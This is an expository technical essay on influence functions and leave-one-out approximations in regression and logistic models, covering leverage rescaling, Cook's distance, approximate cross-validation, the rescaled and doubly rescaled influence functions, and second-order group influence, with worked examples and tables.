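Cook posed a puzzle that shows how badly the order can go wrong. He described four points by their studentized residuals (each residual divided by its own standard error) and the variances of their residuals, and asked which was most critical. From his numbers one can work out the leverages and ordinary residuals, and then how far removing each point would move the model's fitted values, as the root of the summed squared changes:

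| Leverage | Size of residual | Movement predicted by influence | Actual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.50 | 2.25 | 3.0 |

All four points matter equally, since with three parameters and 27 observations, removing any one of them would move the coefficients to the edge of their 95 percent confidence region. But the influence function makes the last point look 7.5 times as important as the first. The first point pulls the fit so close to itself that its residual is small, and only dividing by 0.10 recovers its effect.

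Finding influential points mainly requires ranking them correctly, while the scale of the effect matters most when checking whether removing a point would overturn a result. Rescaling a single point's influence never changes the sign of its effect on a linear evaluation function, because 1 − h_i is positive.

### Points with several outputs

A softmax classifier with K classes computes K scores for each point, so a point adds up to K − 1 directions of curvature instead of one. The scalar 1 − h_i then becomes a small matrix. Let J_i hold the derivatives of the point's scores with respect to all the parameters, let p be the vector of predicted class probabilities, and let s be p minus the vector that has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The curvature of the loss in the scores is A = diag(p) − ppᵀ, and the leave-one-out Newton step is

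H⁻¹J_iᵀ (I − A·J_iH⁻¹J_iᵀ)⁻¹ s.

This is the formula for removing a group, with one point's K scores in place of the group's k points. For the ten handwritten digits, the model has 7,840 parameters, but the extra work per point is only solving a 10 × 10 system. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the same identity helps whenever each sample makes a low-rank contribution to the Hessian.

Unlike a scalar, the matrix can change the direction of the estimate. Suppose a model with three classes gives a point probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and J_iH⁻¹J_iᵀ is 0.8 times the identity. The point then adds curvature only in the direction that raises the first class's score and lowers the second's equally, and its leverage in that direction is 0.4. If its label is the first class, its gradient lies in that direction and the correction multiplies the influence by 1/0.6, or 1.67. If its label is the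 third class, its gradient is perpendicular to that direction and the correction does almost nothing. Two points with identical features can therefore need very different corrections, which cannot happen in binary logistic regression.

### From deleted observations to cross-validation

The factor 1/(1 − h_i) is much older than its use in machine learning. David Allen's 1974 PRESS (prediction sum of squares) statistic adds up the squared errors that a least-squares model makes on each point when it is trained on the others. Each error is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − h_i, so one fit yields all of them. In the fourteen-point example, this division raises a large point's residual from 1.2 to 1.71 and the sum of squares from 7.2 to 10.5, which shows how much testing the model on its own training data understates its error.

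Cook's 1977 paper turned the same algebra from measuring prediction error to measuring influence on the coefficients. His distance for point i is

D_i = (t_i²/p) · h_i/(1 − h_i),

where t_i is the studentized residual and p, here, is the number of coefficients. It separates two reasons for a point to matter, an unusual label and an unusual position. For 1951, the most influential year in the employment data, the ratio h/(1 − h) is 1.60, which corresponds to a leverage of about 0.62. The influence function would have shown less than 40 percent of the movement in the coefficients. That data set has sixteen years and seven coefficients, so such leverages are not surprising.

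Logistic regression has no exact shortcut for computing the effect of deleting a point. As Rodríguez explains in notes on generalized linear models, the exact calculation requires iterating to convergence again for each observation. In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) observed that the fit is extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme points, and built measures of their effect from quantities that the ordinary fit already produces. Rodríguez credits him with showing that the linear-model formula, with leverages from a weighted version of the same matrix, gives a one-step approximation to the deletion effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins credit him with noticing that the leave-one-out Newton step is remarkably accurate for logistic regression.

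Statistical software still reports Pregibon's measures. The guide *Regression Diagnostics* gives two, C_i = χ_i²·h_i/(1 − h_i)² and C̄_i = χ_i²·h_i/(1 − h_i), where χ_i² is the squared residual divided by ŷ_i(1 − ŷ_i). Both are squared lengths of the same Newton step Δ. C_i uses the full-data curvature H, so it equals ΔᵀHΔ, and C̄_i uses the curvature of the retained points. For the logistic point at x = 3 they are 0.96 and 0.60. *Generalized Linear Model Diagnostics Using the Deviance and Single Case Deletions* (Williams, 1987) applies Pregibon's approximation to the change in a model's deviance, a measure of its misfit, and uses the result to derive residuals for finding outliers.

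Approximate leave-one-out cross-validation brings the two uses together. It takes one Newton step for each point and tests the resulting model on that point. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, write the predicted score for the left-out point as

x_iᵀθ̂ + (s_i/b_i) · h_i/(1 − h_i).

For the logistic point at x = 3, this is 0 + (−2)(0.6) = −1.2, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.231. Retraining gives 0.229, while the influence function gives 0.32 and the model trained with the point gives 0.50.

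Before Rahnama Rad and Maleki, others had extended PRESS to ridge-penalized logistic regression, support vector machines and survival models. But except for linear ridge regression, there was no evidence that such approximations work when the number of features is comparable to the number of observations. Cross-validation with few folds is unreliable in that setting. In a simulated regression with 1,000 features and 250 observations, Rahnama Rad and Maleki found that 3-, 5- and 10-fold cross-validation all overstated the prediction error, because leaving out a whole fold damages the model too much.

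Their main theorem shows that as n and d grow at a fixed ratio, the largest error in any left-out point's predicted score shrinks like 1/√d, up to powers of log n. The theorem assumes Gaussian features, second derivatives that change smoothly, and curvature that stays above a fixed positive level. In their experiments, the approximation was accurate over a wide range of penalties but deteriorated when λ was extremely small, especially with more features than observations. They consider this harmless for choosing λ, since the best values tended to lie outside that range. It matters more for data attribution, where the penalty may be weak for other reasons. The method also remained accurate on recordings from a rat's neurons, with 10,000 very sparse features that violate the Gaussian assumption. It took 7 seconds on that data, while refitting took almost 17 hours.

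Approximating leave-one-out cross-validation in high dimensions is useful only if the exact version estimates prediction error well. Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020), in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error*, show that the exact version is a consistent estimate of prediction error in high dimensions, and that a growing number of approximate versions are consistent too.

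Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, asked whether the approximation is good enough for model selection. They bounded the gap between approximate and exact cross-validation at order 1/n². The bound holds for any data set that meets its curvature and smoothness conditions, however the data arose, and for all values of λ at once. The parameters of a model tuned by the approximate method therefore lie within order 1/n of those from exact cross-validation, a difference that is small compared with the sampling error.

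The two papers also differ in how they handle penalties with a kink at zero, such as the lasso's sum of absolute values. Rahnama Rad and Maleki compute leverages using only the features with nonzero coefficients, which assumes that the same features stay in the model after the point is removed. Wilson and colleagues show that earlier extensions to such penalties do not satisfy the strong guarantees of the smooth case. They propose a proximal Newton step, which replaces the loss with a quadratic but keeps the penalty unchanged.

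### Bias in high dimensions

Wilson and colleagues also prove that cross-validation with the plain influence function differs from the Newton-step version by only order 1/n². This bound treats the sizes of the gradients and second derivatives as constants. With features of ordinary size, however, a point's squared gradient and its curvature both grow in proportion to d, so the leading term of the bound grows like (d/n)². If d is a fixed fraction of n, that term does not shrink as n grows, and the bound does not show that the division by 1 − h_i is unnecessary.

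Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, show that the influence function fails in this setting. When the evaluation function is the loss at a new test point and n and d grow at a fixed ratio, the influence estimate equals (1 − h_i) times the true leave-one-out effect, plus an error of order 1/n up to powers of log n. The true effects are of order 1/√n for many common losses, so the extra error becomes negligible as n grows. The factor 1 − h_i remains because leverage does not vanish. For common losses and penalties, they find that leverage stays of order 1/(1 + λ).

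The result covers generalized linear models with convex, twice-differentiable losses. The penalty must be strongly convex and separate into one term per parameter, and the features must be independent Gaussian draws, scaled to keep predictions at an ordinary size. The losses must grow no faster than a polynomial, and very large labels must be rare. Deep networks satisfy neither the convexity condition nor linearity in the features.

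Their estimator, Newfluence, differs from the usual influence on test loss in two ways: it divides the parameter change by 1 − h_i, and it evaluates the test loss at the new parameters instead of linearizing it. They compared both estimates with retraining, using logistic regression with an L2 penalty on synthetic data that always had twice as many features as training points. For each of 100 test points, they ranked the training points by estimated effect and by true effect, then computed Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order.

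| Penalty λ | Average leverage | τ, influence function | τ, Newfluence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The values hardly changed between 250 and 1,000 training points. The effective degrees of freedom that Zou and colleagues report imply average leverages that correspond to correction factors of about 3.2 and 1.05. Under the weak penalty, the influence function is therefore off by a factor of about three in size, but a τ of 0.88 means that it still orders 94 percent of pairs correctly. Zou and colleagues warn that a highly influential point may look unimportant. Their theory allows this, but their averages suggest that it is uncommon in data of this kind. All features are drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, so leverages should differ mainly through ŷ(1 − ŷ), and the comparison doesn't cover the extreme positions that Cook had in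 mind. It also doesn't separate the effect of the rescaling from that of evaluating the loss exactly.

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested single removals on a classifier of real truck and automobile images. They added test images to its training data one at a time, each with the wrong label, and estimated how removing the added image would change the model's prediction for it. The influence function tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled estimates were much closer to the results of retraining. A mislabeled image has the most effect on the prediction for itself. That effect is proportional to h_i/(1 − h_i), but the influence function's estimate is proportional to h_i. A check based on plain influence would therefore understate the harm most for the added images with the highest leverage.

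## Adding rescaled effects to predict a group

Dividing a point's influence by 1 − h_i gives the Newton step for removing that point alone. The rescaled influence function (RIF) estimates the effect of removing a group by adding up these single-point steps. Rubinstein and Hopkins wanted an estimate nearly as accurate as a Newton step for the whole group, but additive and quicker to compute. For any twice-differentiable loss, they define

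RIF_i = (H − H_i)⁻¹g_i and θ̂_T ≈ θ̂ + Σ_{i∈T} RIF_i,

where H_i is the second-derivative matrix of point i's loss. In a generalized linear model, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Fit the model on all n points and factor the Hessian H at the trained parameters, so that linear systems in H become easy to solve.
2. For each point, compute the loss derivatives s_i and b_i, and solve for v_i = H⁻¹x_i.
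3. Compute the leverage h_i = b_i·x_iᵀv_i.
4. Compute RIF_i = s_i·v_i/(1 − h_i).
5. For any set T, add the RIF_i of its members to θ̂, and evaluate f at the result.

The vector v_i supplies both the influence and the leverage, so the correction needs no further matrix inversion. Only the last step depends on T.

In the fourteen-point example, each of the two large points has a rescaled influence of −0.171. Adding these gives an estimate of −0.343 for removing both points, but the true change is −0.60.

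### What the sum leaves out

RIF ignores every interaction between two removed points. To see where the interactions enter, take least squares and remove two points, i and j. Let h_ij = x_iᵀH⁻¹x_j be their cross-leverage, which is the off-diagonal entry of B_TK. Solving the 2 × 2 system in the Newton step gives

u_i = [(1 − h_j)s_i + h_ij·s_j] / [(1 − h_i)(1 − h_j) − h_ij²],

where u_i is the loss derivative at point i after both points have left. Hu and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the change in a prediction. Setting h_ij to zero leaves u_i = s_i/(1 − h_i), which is what RIF uses. It is the loss derivative at point i when only point i has left and point j is still in the training set.

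This makes a big difference for the two large points. Removing one copy leaves the line 1.71 from the point, because the other copy still pulls the line toward it. Removing both leaves the line 3 away, but RIF uses 1.71 for each copy.

For c identical copies with leverage h each, RIF recovers a fraction (1 − ch)/(1 − h) of the true change in least squares, while the influence function recovers 1 − ch. Suppose that the removed copies together always supply 60 percent of the curvature in their direction:

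| Copies removed | Leverage of each | Share recovered by influence function | Share recovered by RIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 40% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 40% | 57% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 40% | 44% |
| 60 | 0.01 | 40% | 40% |

When the same curvature is spread over more copies, each copy accounts for less of it, so RIF's estimate approaches the influence function's. Near-duplicates, such as several photographs of one object, have much the same effect.

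RIF is exact in least squares when the removed points have no cross-leverage. Suppose a model y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ has five training points on each axis, one at distance 2 with label 4 and four at distance 1 with label 1. The Hessian is diagonal, with both diagonal entries equal to 8, and both slopes are 1.5. Each distant point has a leverage of 4/8 = 0.5 and an influence of −0.25 on the slope for its axis. RIF doubles this to −0.5. Removing both distant points does lower each slope by 0.5, to 1.0, because neither point affects the other's slope.

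Most groups lie between these extremes, and RIF does not always improve on the influence function. In the fourteen-point example, removing one large point and six small ones leaves exactly half of each kind, so the slope stays at 1.6. The influence function correctly predicts no change, because the large point's −0.12 cancels the small points' combined +0.12. RIF enlarges the large point's influence much more than the small ones', so it predicts a change of −0.047.

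Still, cross-leverages tend to be small when the features have many dimensions. Without a penalty, the n × n matrix of leverages and cross-leverages (scaled to be symmetric if the loss is not squared error) is a projection, so it equals its own square. The squared cross-leverages of point i with all other points therefore sum to h_i(1 − h_i). With 1,000 points and 500 parameters, the average leverage is 0.5, while a typical cross-leverage is about √(0.25/999) = 0.016. RIF keeps the leverages and drops the cross-leverages, but there are many more cross-leverages, and they can add up if the removed points resemble each other or if the set is large.

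### Tests against retraining

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared RIF, the influence function and the Newton step with retraining, using tasks with two classes. For most tasks, they used a pretrained network with fixed weights to turn each image, sound clip or text into a vector, called a frozen embedding, and trained only a logistic regression on these vectors. For the Enron emails, they used word counts instead of embeddings.

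| Data set | Task | n | d | d/n | 5% of the training points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 | 80 |
| Cat vs Dog | Image classification | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 480 |
| Truck vs Automobile | Image classification | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 480 |
| Dogfish | Image classification | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 | 90 |
| Enron | Spam detection | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 | 207 |
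| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 | 2,000 |

The main comparison used the first five. The researchers kept Koh and colleagues' penalties for Dogfish and Enron, and set a very weak penalty of 10⁻⁵ for the new data sets. They also trained to a strict stopping criterion, so that differences between two models would come from the removed data, not the optimizer's starting point.

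They chose the k training points to remove in several ways. For some sets, they took a cluster of the k points closest to a random point, either in a single random feature or in overall distance. For others, they ranked the training points by influence on test loss or on test predictions and removed a random half of the 2k highest or lowest. They also removed random sets. Each method produced one set at each of 40 sizes between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training data.

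For each set, they estimated the change in three evaluation functions. The first two were the total predicted probability of one class and the total loss, both over a mix of random and high-loss test points. The third was self-loss, which they describe as the loss on the training set with the removed points included. They evaluated each function at the estimated parameters and found that linearizing it instead made little difference.

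RIF's predictions were close to the retraining results on nearly every data set and evaluation function, and usually agreed with the Newton step. Because many of the removed sets were clusters, this is decent evidence that ignoring interactions is often harmless for ordinary groups of similar points. But none of the sets contained more than 5 percent of the data, whereas Koh and colleagues had removed up to 25 percent. The researchers also used the ordinary influence function to pick the high-ranking sets, so the tests may include few sets that only the rescaling would identify as important.

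RIF remained accurate on Cat vs Dog, where the influence function ranked some sets in the wrong order. If every point had the average leverage, which would be only 0.21 without a penalty, RIF would multiply every influence by 1.27 and leave the order unchanged. The removed sets must therefore have differed considerably in leverage.

#### More data or a stronger penalty

The researchers also drew random subsamples of the IMDB reviews to test how the ratio of n to d affects self-loss estimates. With far more reviews than features, RIF and the influence function gave nearly the same estimates. As the sample shrank, the influence function became less accurate, while RIF mostly stayed close to the retraining results. The average leverage without a penalty explains this pattern. It is about 0.013 for all 40,000 reviews, a correction of roughly 1 percent, but it would be 0.51 for 1,000 reviews,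 which would double the typical influence.

Strengthening the penalty has an effect similar to adding data, as the Dogfish results showed. A stronger penalty shrinks both the leverages and the cross-leverages, so it reduces the error RIF corrects as well as the error RIF makes.

#### Where RIF missed

RIF was visibly less accurate on ESC-50 and on the smallest IMDB samples. Rubinstein and Hopkins list both as limitations but do not explain them. For IMDB, part of the reason may be that interactions matter more as leverage rises. The Newton step inverts the matrix I − B_TK. With no penalty, a point with leverage h has a diagonal entry of 1 − h in this matrix. If a random 5 percent of the points are removed, the root of the summed squares of the other entries in its row is about √(0.05·h(1 − h)). This is less than 3 percent of the diagonal entry at h = 0.013 and 22 percent at h = 0.5.

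ESC-50 has 50 categories of sound with 40 clips each, and about 32 clips per category are in the training set. A cluster of 80 clips could contain nearly all the training clips from about two categories, so removing it would be much like removing both copies of the large point. This explanation is plausible but untested. The Newton step's error, which comes from curvature changing as the parameters move, could also contribute.

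#### Mislabeled images

The earlier test with mislabeled truck and automobile images simulates an attack meant to make the model misclassify one particular image. Rubinstein and Hopkins measured the effect on that image's logit, the linear score xᵀθ, so all of RIF's advantage over the influence function in this test comes from the rescaling. They conclude that RIF would detect some attacks that influence functions would miss. The experiment supports this indirectly, since it compares estimated effects with actual ones and doesn't test a rule for flagging images.

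It also removes only one image at a time, so it never uses the sum over points. An attacker could exploit the sum by adding several copies of the same mislabeled image. Suppose one copy supplies as much curvature in its direction as all the clean data, and the logistic weights stay fixed. A single copy then has a leverage of 0.5, and RIF matches the Newton step. With four copies, each has a leverage of 0.2, and RIF captures only 25 percent (0.2/0.8) of the Newton step for removing all four, while the influence function captures 20 percent. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect RIF to be a secure general defense against such attacks.

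### A second rescaling for large random sets

RIF can miss a large part of the effect even when no two points are especially similar. A simple example is the mean of 100 numbers, which is a least-squares fit with x = 1 for every point. The Hessian is 100 and each leverage is 0.01. Removing 20 numbers leaves a curvature of 80, so the exact change is g_T/80. The influence function gives g_T/100, which is 20 percent too small. RIF gives g_T/99, which is hardly better, because it adjusts each point's effect for the 1 percent of curvature lost by removing that point alone, not the 20 percent lost by removing all 20.

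Something similar happens whenever a large set leaves at random. On average, k random points carry a fraction k/n of the curvature in every direction, so the retained points' Hessian is about (n − k)/n times the original. Its inverse is about n/(n − k) times the original inverse. In the 2026 version of *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the RIF estimate by this factor. They call the result the doubly rescaled influence function (DRIF):

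θ̂_T ≈ θ̂ + n/(n − k) · Σ_{i∈T} RIF_i.

For the mean, DRIF gives (100/80)·g_T/99, which is 1 percent too large.

An exact expression for the error explains why the factor works. Subtracting the RIF estimate from the Newton step leaves

(H − H_T)⁻¹ Σ_{i∈T} (H_T − H_i)·RIF_i.

The matrix H_T − H_i is the curvature of the other removed points, which RIF left in place when it removed point i. It has no negative eigenvalues, so in a random set its contributions add up steadily as k grows. For DRIF, the corresponding expression (DRIF minus the Newton step) is

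n/(n − k) · (H − H_T)⁻¹ Σ_{i∈T} [(k/n)(H − H_i) − (H_T − H_i)]·RIF_i.

The bracket now holds the difference between the curvature an average set would remove and the curvature this set removes. For a random set, this difference is close to zero on average, leaving only chance fluctuations. Matching the average exactly would require a factor of (n − 1)/(n − k), which would also make the example of the mean exact, but the two factors hardly differ when n is large.

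#### Tests with random removals

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested all four estimates on sets of k points drawn uniformly at random. One test used synthetic logistic regression data, with n = 65,536 points, d = 512 independent Gaussian features and true parameters that depend on only one feature. The other used BERT embeddings of the IMDB reviews, prepared as in the 2025 paper. They measured the error of the estimated parameters against retraining in a norm weighted by XᵀX, which is the square root of the summed squared errors in the model's linear predictions for the training points.

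In both tests, the Newton step and DRIF were much more accurate than RIF and the influence function, especially for large k. The theorems in the same paper assume that d is well below √n (256 for the synthetic data). Both data sets have too many features to meet this assumption, so DRIF's advantage evidently extends beyond the case the theorems cover.

These results differ from those of 2025, where RIF nearly matched the Newton step, partly because the ratio of features to points is different. The average leverage is about d/n and the removed share is k/n, so the correction for set size outweighs the correction for leverage once k exceeds d. In the five main data sets of 2025, the largest removed sets had between 80 and 480 points, always fewer than the number of features. Leverage was substantial, and the factor n/(n − k) never exceeded 1.053. In the synthetic data of 2026, the average leverage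 is 0.008, so RIF corrects the influence function by less than 1 percent, which is less than the correction needed for removing a few thousand points at random.

How visible RIF's shortfall is also depends on which points are removed. When they all push the model in the same direction, the parameters move far and the curvature changes along the way, so the Newton step itself becomes less accurate, which can hide the shortfall. In a random set, the gradients largely cancel and the parameters move little, so the Newton step is very accurate and a shortfall of a few percent stands out. Even an error of 5 percent, though, is hard to see in a scatter plot of predicted against actual changes.

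#### When the second factor hurts

DRIF relies on the removed set being typical of the data. The following table applies it to the least-squares examples above, including the model with points on two axes:

| Points removed | Influence function | RIF | DRIF | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large points of 14 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.40 | −0.60 |
| Twelve small points of 14 | +0.24 | +0.25 | +1.74 | +0.40 |
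| One large and six small points of 14 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Both distant points of 10 on two axes (each slope) | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.63 | −0.50 |

For the two large points, DRIF moves in the right direction but not far enough, because they make up 14 percent of the data but 60 percent of the curvature. The twelve small points make up 86 percent of the data but only 40 percent of the curvature, so multiplying by 14/2 = 7 gives more than four times the true change. Removing most of a data set is an extreme case, but DRIF generally tends to overshoot when the removed points have a smaller share of the curvature, in the directions that matter, than of the data.

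In the two-axis example, RIF is exact. Each distant point contributes half the curvature on its own axis, which RIF accounts for, and none on the other point's axis. DRIF overshoots by 25 percent because its factor of 10/8 corrects for an interaction between the points that doesn't exist. Even for a single point in least squares, where RIF is exact, DRIF is too large by a factor of n/(n − 1).

A penalty kept separate from the individual losses causes a similar overshoot, because removing points doesn't reduce the penalty's curvature. If the penalty supplies half the curvature in some direction, removing a random 20 percent of the points lowers the total curvature in that direction by only 10 percent. The right factor for that direction is 1/0.9 = 1.11, while DRIF uses 1.25. This overshoot doesn't occur if each point's loss includes a share of the penalty, as in Koh and Liang's convention.

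For sets of a fixed size k and a linear evaluation function, the second rescaling, used in DRIF, multiplies every estimate by the same number, so DRIF ranks the sets as RIF does and picks the same k points as the most influential. It can change the order only among sets of different sizes, because the factor is greater for larger sets. For the same reason, DRIF is additive only for a fixed k. In the example of the mean, the factor is 100/90 for removing ten numbers and 100/80 for removing twenty, so the estimate for two groups of ten together exceeds the sum of their separate estimates. The factor is therefore mainly useful for predicting the size of a change, for example in cross-validation that leaves out a fifth of the data at a time.

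### Who proposed the sum

Rubinstein and Hopkins (NeurIPS 2025) write that, to the best of their knowledge, adding leave-one-out Newton steps to estimate a group effect is new. The idea was already used for least squares, where the Newton step for one point is exact. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) credits Kuschnig and colleagues (2021) with summing exact single-point effects in that setting, and Hu and colleagues studied the same sum as a way to search for influential sets.

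The general RIF formula also appeared before the RIF paper. Huang and colleagues define it for differentiable losses in an appendix to a May 2025 version of their paper, where they call it the "Additive One-step Newton" estimate. They too describe it as new outside least squares, but all their experiments used least squares. Zou and colleagues independently derived the factor 1/(1 − h_i) for generalized linear models at about the same time, but applied it only to single removals.

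In their 2026 ICML paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins correct the record by crediting this approach to Hu, Huang, Zou and their colleagues as well as to their own earlier work. The credit to Zou and colleagues is generous, because they do not add effects over a group. The 2025 paper contributed the name, the comparison with retraining for groups in logistic regression, and a bound on the distance between RIF and the Newton step.

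## Second-order expansions that keep interactions between removed points

A Taylor expansion in the removed weight lies between RIF, which drops every interaction between removed points, and the Newton step, which keeps them all. Its first term is the influence-function estimate, and its second term adds a contribution from each pair of removed points.

To derive it, remove only a fraction t of every point in T. Let θ(t) minimize the loss that is left, L(θ) − t·ℓ_T(θ), where ℓ_T is the total loss on the points in T. The gradient of that loss is zero for every t:

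∇L(θ(t)) − t∇ℓ_T(θ(t)) = 0.

Differentiating once and setting t = 0 gives θ′ = H⁻¹g_T, which is the influence estimate for the whole set, IF_T. Differentiating again gives

Hθ″ = 2H_Tθ′ − ∇³L[θ′, θ′].

Here ∇³L[v, v] is the rate at which the Hessian changes as the parameters move along v, multiplied by v. Full removal means t = 1, where the Taylor series up to second order is θ̂ + θ′ + ½θ″. So

θ̂_T ≈ θ̂ + IF_T + H⁻¹H_T·IF_T − ½H⁻¹∇³L[IF_T, IF_T].

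*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) derives the same two second-order terms for any change in the weights. One term accounts for the loss of the removed points' curvature, H_T, and the other for any change in curvature as the parameters move.

In least squares, the third derivatives are zero, so only the H_T term remains. In logistic regression, the third-derivative term can be larger than the H_T term. Leverage rescaling did badly on one of the logistic regressions above, which had eight points at x = 1 and five at x = 2. For that regression, the table shows the estimated change in slope from removing the point at x = 2 labeled 0 and, separately, from removing one of the four points there labeled 1.

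| Estimate | Point labeled 0 | Point labeled 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.545 | −0.0606 |
| With the H_T term | 0.605 | −0.0672 |
| With both second-order terms | 0.769 | −0.0652 |
| Newton step | 0.612 | −0.0680 |
| Retraining | 0.993 | −0.0657 |

For the point labeled 0, the third-derivative term adds 0.164 and the H_T term adds only 0.060. Removing the point lowers the curvature by 11 percent. Moving the slope by 0.545 would lower the curvature by about 60 percent if the third derivative stayed constant, and the second-order term includes half of that reduction.

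The third-derivative term depends on the square of the influence, so it is positive in both columns. It lengthens the upward move and shortens the downward one, where the Newton step slightly overshoots. The term is tiny for a set whose gradients nearly cancel, even if removing the set also removes a lot of curvature.

### A truncated Newton step

Without the third and higher derivatives, the full expansion becomes a geometric series,

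IF_T + H⁻¹H_T·IF_T + (H⁻¹H_T)²·IF_T + …

The series sums to (I − H⁻¹H_T)⁻¹H⁻¹g_T = (H − H_T)⁻¹g_T, which is the Newton step. It is the series in B_TK from the section on the Newton step, written in parameter space. For the two large points in the fourteen-point example, H⁻¹H_T is 18/30 = 0.6. The partial sums after one, two and three terms are −0.24, −0.384 and −0.470, and they converge to −0.60.

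The series converges faster in directions where the removed points supply a smaller share μ of the curvature. After m terms, the estimate falls short of the Newton step in a given direction by a fraction μ^m.

| Share of curvature removed, μ | Missing after two terms | Terms needed to come within 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | 2 |
| 0.60 | 36% | 10 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 459 |

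For convex losses, the series converges whenever the loss on the retained points, including any penalty, has positive curvature in every direction. A penalty of strength λ also limits how slowly the series can converge. The bound that Koh and colleagues prove on D(w) implies that μ is at most σ/(σ + λ), where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the unpenalized Hessian. For the weak penalties in their experiments, this limit is close to 1, so convergence can still be slow.

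If the loss is not convex, the series can diverge even where the Newton step is well behaved. Suppose the total curvature in some direction is 10 and the removed points contribute −15. The retained curvature is then 25, and the Newton step is 0.4 times the influence estimate. But the series has ratio −1.5, so its first three partial sums are 1, −0.5 and 1.75 times the influence estimate, and the swings keep growing.

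### Weights that keep the same sum

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, expand along a different path. They give each point in the group the weight 1 + ε and every other point the weight 1 − εp/(1 − p), where p = k/n is the fraction of the data in the group, so the weights always sum to n. At ε = −1, the group has weight zero and every other point has weight 1/(1 − p). Multiplying the whole loss by a constant does not move its minimum, so this path ends at the same retrained model as before, although the truncated series differ.

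In the notation used here, the weighted loss is

(1 − εp/(1 − p))·L + (ε/(1 − p))·ℓ_T.

Write its minimizer as θ̂ + εa + ε²b + …, set the gradient to zero and collect the powers of ε. The terms in ε give

a = −IF_T/(1 − p).

The terms in ε², once the third derivative is dropped, give

b = (p·a − H⁻¹H_T·a)/(1 − p).

The factor 1/(1 − p) is the n/(n − k) that DRIF uses. The vector b depends on how the group's curvature, H_T, differs from pH, the curvature of an average set of the same size. If the two are equal, b is zero and the first-order term alone equals the Newton step. For the mean of 100 numbers with 20 removed, this expansion gives the exact answer, g_T/80, while two terms of the plain series give g_T/83.3.

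Keeping the sum fixed changes the ratio of the series from μ to (μ − p)/(1 − p). For the large pair, the ratio falls from 0.60 to 0.53. For the twelve small points, whose share of the data far exceeds their share of the curvature, the ratio is −3.2, so the series diverges. Its second-order estimate is −3.70, while the plain series gives +0.34 and the true change is +0.40. With a convex loss, this divergence cannot happen if the group contains less than half of the data.

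The two paths also end at different models when the penalty is kept separate from the individual losses, because scaling up the retained losses weakens the penalty relative to them, whereas removing points from a sum strengthens it.

### Getting the signs right

Removal means ε = −1, so the change in the parameters is −a + b. Written out, this is

[(1 − 2p)/(1 − p)²]·IF_T + [1/(1 − p)²]·H⁻¹H_T·IF_T.

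Basu and colleagues use these signs in their formula for selecting influential groups. For the large pair, p = 1/7 and the two parts are −0.233 and −0.196. Their total, −0.429, is closer to −0.60 than the plain series' −0.384.

Their main theorem, however, defines second-order group influence as the sum a + b. This corresponds to ε = +1, which doubles the group's weight instead of removing it. In the example the sum is 0.280 − 0.149 = 0.131, while doubling the weight actually raises the slope by 0.183. Reversing the sign of a first-order influence converts the effect of adding weight into the effect of removing it, but this fails for the second-order sum because only odd-order terms change sign. Reversing the sign here gives −0.131, which is a worse estimate of the effect of removal than the plain influence estimate of −0.24.

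The theorem's wording is also misleading. It relies on defining the second term as the second derivative with respect to ε, but the formula that Basu and colleagues derive is the coefficient of ε², which is half of that derivative. The series uses this coefficient, so the formula should not be halved again.

### Tests on linear models

Basu and colleagues compared first- and second-order estimates with retraining, mainly for the loss at a test point that the model had misclassified. They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the estimates and the actual effects lie on a rising straight line.

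The synthetic data had 10,000 points from two overlapping Gaussian classes with five features. For randomly chosen groups, the second-order estimates from logistic regression stayed fairly close to the actual effects even when the group was 60 percent of the data, while the first-order estimates were far off. A random group of 6,000 points in five dimensions supplies nearly 60 percent of the curvature in every direction. Most of the first-order shortfall should therefore come from omitting the factor 1/(1 − p), which is 2.5 here, and little from the comparison of curvatures.

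On the MNIST digits, they removed 500 groups of each size and repeated the experiment ten times.

| Groups removed from MNIST | Gain in correlation from the second-order term |
|---|---|
| Random, small | Marginal |
| Random, more than 36% of the data | Almost always above 40% |
| Random, 50% of the data | Above 55% |
| Same digit, 100 to 3,500 images | At least 15% at every size |

The gain did not rise steadily with group size. On the small Iris data set, with 200 random groups of each size, the gain was again larger once the groups exceeded a third of the data.

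Small random groups gain little because b is small. It contains the factor p, and a random group's curvature is close to the average. Images of the same digit, however, resemble each other, so their curvature differs from the average even in a small group.

Basu and colleagues report group sizes from 1.6 to 60 percent of the training data. If they trained on all of MNIST, the upper end cannot apply to same-digit groups, because each digit makes up only about a tenth of the images. In that case, 3,500 images would be only about 6 percent of the full training set.

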